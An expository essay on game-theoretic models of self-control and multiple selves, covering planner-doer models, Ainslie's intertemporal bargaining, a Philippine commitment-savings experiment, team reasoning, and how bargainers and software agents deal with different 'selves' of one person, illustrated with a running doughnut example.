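In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage describes Thomas Schelling's 1978 "egonomics" as a non-cooperative game among a person's selves, meaning that the selves can't simply make binding agreements with each other. They share a body but sometimes have different preferences. Hiding cigarettes or joining a Christmas savings club is a move one self makes to limit another.

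Shefrin and Thaler (1978) objected in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* that economists had discussed changing plans and precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. In their model, a person has a far-sighted planner and a series of doers who each care only about the present. The doers take all the actions, so the planner has to limit their options or change how those options feel. Mara's planner might, for example, teach her to feel guilty about eating doughnuts. A doer who ignored the later harm completely would need guilt greater than 4 to resist. The morning self in the game above would need only a little more than 1, because it already counts half the harm.

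David Laibson's 1997 model of saving has no separate planner. Each self is the whole person at one moment and gives extra weight to its own present. On this model, Mara seems wise in the evening only because there is no doughnut in front of her. If a neighbour brought one round at nine o'clock, she would value it at 1 and eat it, whereas a planner of Shefrin and Thaler's kind would still object. The two models draw the boundary differently, and an observer could test them by offering Mara a doughnut in the evening.

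Laibson also used his model to explain why people might keep savings in assets that are hard to sell quickly. A house or a pension protects the money from later selves, much as route B protects Mara from the bakery.

### Bargaining with tomorrow

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks people can resist temptation without a detour or a locked account. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, he argues that people come to see repeated, similar choices as moves in a game between their successive selves, much like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated. Each morning, Mara would most like to eat a doughnut that day and have every later Mara resist.

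Suppose she believes that today's choice will also settle what she does on n later days. If she buys today, she will buy on all of them, and if she resists today, she will resist on all of them. Each later doughnut is worth (4 − 6)/2 = −1 to her now, so buying is worth

1 − n.

If only one later day depends on today's choice, she is indifferent. If two or more do, she prefers to resist. She is just as impatient as before, and the doughnut smells just as good, but she is now choosing between having a habit and not having it.

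Her belief doesn't have to be so extreme. If giving in today raised her chance of buying on each later day by only 10 percentage points, buying would be worth 1 − 0.1 × n with n later days, so resisting would be better once n reached 11. This may explain why people find it easier to keep rules with clear limits. A purchase on Tuesday clearly breaks the rule "never on weekdays", but if the rule is "not too often", she can believe that buying a doughnut today is no sign that she'll buy one tomorrow.

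Ainslie argues that today's choice affects tomorrow's because she uses it to predict her own behaviour, and that prediction changes her motivation. When she sees herself resist, she has more reason to expect that she will resist later, and that expectation gives her something to lose the next morning. If the purchase were only a sign of what she is like, avoiding it to get a better sign would look like superstition, and the problem would resemble the absent-minded driver's.

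The bargain is fragile. Suppose the bakery will close for good on Friday and Mara knows it. On Friday, no later morning depends on her choice, so she buys. On Thursday she can foresee this, so she knows that holding out won't protect Friday, and she buys then too. The same reasoning works back to Monday. Even without a last day, she can lapse today and declare that the real rule starts tomorrow. Her later selves have good reason to accept the fresh start, because giving up altogether would hurt them. But if she expects them to accept it, she loses almost nothing by lapsing today.

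A game with no known last day therefore has at least two equilibria, one in which Mara resists each morning as long as she has never given in before, and one in which she buys every morning. Which one occurs depends on what she expects of herself, not on her payoffs or the number of players. This may be why one bad week sometimes ends years of restraint.

Ainslie's later paper *Willpower with and without effort* (2021) distinguishes this kind of resolve from suppression, in which someone keeps a temptation out of her mind by effort. If Mara hurries past the window thinking hard about her tax return, she is suppressing the craving, and we don't need a bargain with her later selves to explain how she resists.

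### A savings account with a lock

Someone who would never give in to temptation has no reason to accept a commitment, even a free one. Economists have therefore offered people commitments to see who takes them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tried this with 1,777 existing or former clients of a rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006).

They designed an account from which clients could not withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in a few emergencies. It paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature. Clients could also buy a coin box that only the bank could unlock.

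Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned 842 of the clients to receive a visit offering the account. Another 466 received visits with the same encouragement to save but could not open the account, and 469 received no visit. Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) accepted.

Before the offer, an interviewer asked everyone to choose between 200 pesos immediately and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5 per cent were more patient about the distant choice, as present bias predicts. Women who did this were more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. Another 19.8 per cent were more patient about the choice between now and a month. Ashraf and colleagues think this was mostly noise, so some of the apparent present bias may be noise too.

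After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those who received no visit. This gain was about 81 per cent of their earlier balances, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Compared with clients who received only encouragement, the average gain was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between these two groups was clearer in the share of clients who increased their savings at all, a measure less sensitive to a few large balances. That share was 5.6 percentage points higher among clients assigned to the offer.

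The clients' decisions fit a game in which an earlier self limits a later one, but half the accounts received no deposits after the opening one. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some people may know enough about themselves to want a commitment but not enough to use it well. Some clients may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from themselves, in which case the relevant game was between the clients and their relatives.

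Shards without foresight could easily have produced the extra savings too, because once an account is open, the bank enforces the restriction whether or not anyone anticipates a temptation. Opening the account is better evidence of foresight, since the account was new and brought no immediate pleasure. But some banks in the region already offered locked boxes, and a client might have learned from experience that putting money out of reach worked out well. People with strong urges to spend would have learned this most often, which could also explain why present-biased women were more interested in the account.

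The test for strategic parts could separate these explanations. For example, the bank could tell some clients that their wages would be unavailable until December anyway, and see whether they immediately lost interest in the account, as people planning around a future temptation would. Ashraf and colleagues did not try this, so their results support strategic selves but do not rule out shards.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine experiment in which households could choose a savings product with instalments, and demand was again high. Anett John, who ran the experiment, reported in 2020 that 55 per cent of the clients who took the product defaulted, apparently because the penalties they had chosen were too weak.

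In Mara's game, a weak commitment can be worse than none. Suppose she promises a friend 1.5, payable later, if she buys a doughnut. At the counter, the promise lowers the value of the doughnut from 1 to 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, so she still buys it and also owes the money. Only a penalty above 2 would stop her. A planner who underestimates how tempted the morning self will be will choose penalties that are too low to stop her but that she still has to pay.

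### When the player is larger than a person

The game with the hidden key has the same structure as Hi-Lo, a two-player game in which each player chooses High or Low without consulting the other. If both choose High, each gets 2; if both choose Low, each gets 1; otherwise they get nothing. High seems the obvious choice, but a player who asks "what should I do?" can only conclude that she should choose whatever she expects the other to choose, and the other player is in the same position.

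Michael Bacharach argued that people escape this circle by asking "what should *we* do?" The pair does best if both choose High, so each chooses High. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, who edited his unfinished book *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), developed this into a general account of team reasoning. Unlike Selten's agent form, which splits one player into many, team reasoning treats several players as a single agent. The reasoning unit may be a couple, a football team or a country, and standard game theory covers only the case in which it is a single player.

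Most people would choose High, but this is weak evidence for the theory. Someone who thought the other player was equally likely to choose either option would also choose High, because it would be worth 1 on average and Low only 0.5.

Team reasoning makes more distinctive predictions in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two flatmates each decide whether to clean the kitchen. If both clean, each gets 6, and if neither does, each gets 5. If only one cleans, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. A flatmate who reasons alone will never clean, because she gets more by not cleaning, whether or not the other cleans.

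Bacharach allowed for the possibility that only some people reason as a team. Say each flatmate does so with probability w and otherwise leaves the kitchen dirty. If the team's plan is to clean, the average payoff per flatmate is

6w² + 8w(1 − w) + 5(1 − w)²,

where the middle term combines the two ways in which only one of them cleans, with an average payoff of 4. The total is higher than 5, the payoff if nobody cleans, only when w is above 2/3. An observer who wants to predict the state of the kitchen therefore needs to know how likely the flatmates are to think of themselves as "we", and their individual payoffs don't reveal that.

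Gold has applied the same idea to one person's successive selves. If Mara asks what her selves on this week's five mornings should do together, five doughnuts bring 20 in pleasure and 30 in later harm, so the plan is to resist. She resists because that is her part in the best plan, whereas in Ainslie's bargain she resists because a lapse today would make later lapses more likely. Team reasoning could therefore lead her to resist even on the last day before the bakery closes. But the theory doesn't yet reliably explain when a hungry person at a counter will identify with her selves on the other days.

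The philosopher and economist Don Ross goes further in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), arguing that whole people are not the basic agents of economics. An economic agent, in his view, has stable and consistent preferences, so if the preferences change, it is a different agent. An insect fits this definition better than a person does. Over a lifetime, a person is more like a country, whose policies change as different groups gain influence.

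Ross thinks people become fairly consistent largely because others need to predict them. A woman who keeps changing her mind about the rent will struggle to find a flatmate, so she has a reason to be consistent. Games between people therefore help create the consistent players that game theorists usually assume. Ross doesn't conclude that people are an illusion or that economists should ignore them.

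This view fits the evidence that people make fairly consistent choices in a single experiment, as Choi and colleagues' Dutch participants did, but reverse their plans over longer periods. However, it relies heavily on how we define an agent. If every change in preference creates a new agent, Mara becomes a different agent whenever the smell of a doughnut changes what she wants, and we need a separate account of why her bank holds all these agents to the same loan. To predict whether she will repay it, treating the whole person as the player may still be most useful.

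### Making a deal with one part

When two people bargain, each as a single agent, they can agree on any deal that makes both better off. If one of them contains several players, the result also depends on which of those players the other side can reach.

Suppose the baker wants to raise his price. At the counter, Mara values a doughnut at 1 more than its usual cost, so he could charge her almost that much extra. If he had to arrange the sale the evening before, she would value the next day's doughnut at −1, and he would have to pay her more than 2 on delivery for her to agree. The highest price he can charge her for the same doughnut therefore changes by 3 depending on when he asks.

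If both Maras had to approve the sale, the evening one would determine the price. Mara would then resemble a committee whose members each have a veto, except that the baker can avoid one member's veto by making his offer when only the other is present. A salesman who says his offer ends in ten minutes does the same. Consumer laws that let people cancel certain purchases within a few days give the absent member a chance to veto.

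The planner can also get outside help. A service that reliably stopped Mara from buying doughnuts would let her take route A. That would improve her position in the evening from −0.5 to 0, so she would pay up to 1 for it the next day. The baker and the service would compete for Mara's money by dealing with different parts of her.

Schrage applies this idea to software that acts on people's behalf. In one of his examples, a finance director has told a program to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent. At 11 p.m., tired and wanting to finish, she tells it to push one through. Schrage argues that such a program always favours one of a person's selves, by default the one giving instructions. He would have it record the conflict and compare her decisions with a charter she wrote after careful thought.

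A supplier who knew her habits could exploit the default. On a £100,000 contract, sending an 8 per cent increase late at night instead of accepting the daytime limit of 5 per cent would earn the supplier an extra £3,000. If the program held late approvals until morning, this tactic would stop working, but she would also be unable to deal with a real emergency at night.

Schrage admits that he uses the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics, and his rule for identifying the players is too broad. He counts as a self anything that can bind or override the others. By this rule, Mara's craving is a self because it overrides her resolutions, even if it is only a reaction to a smell and involves no anticipation.

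The distinction affects how other people can influence Mara. The baker can bargain with a morning self that looks ahead, by offering it a free tenth doughnut if it gets her past the shop nine times. He can't bargain with a shard, but he could trigger the craving at once by piping the smell from his oven to a vent on route B. The planner would then be the only player left to respond to him, and might start taking the bus.
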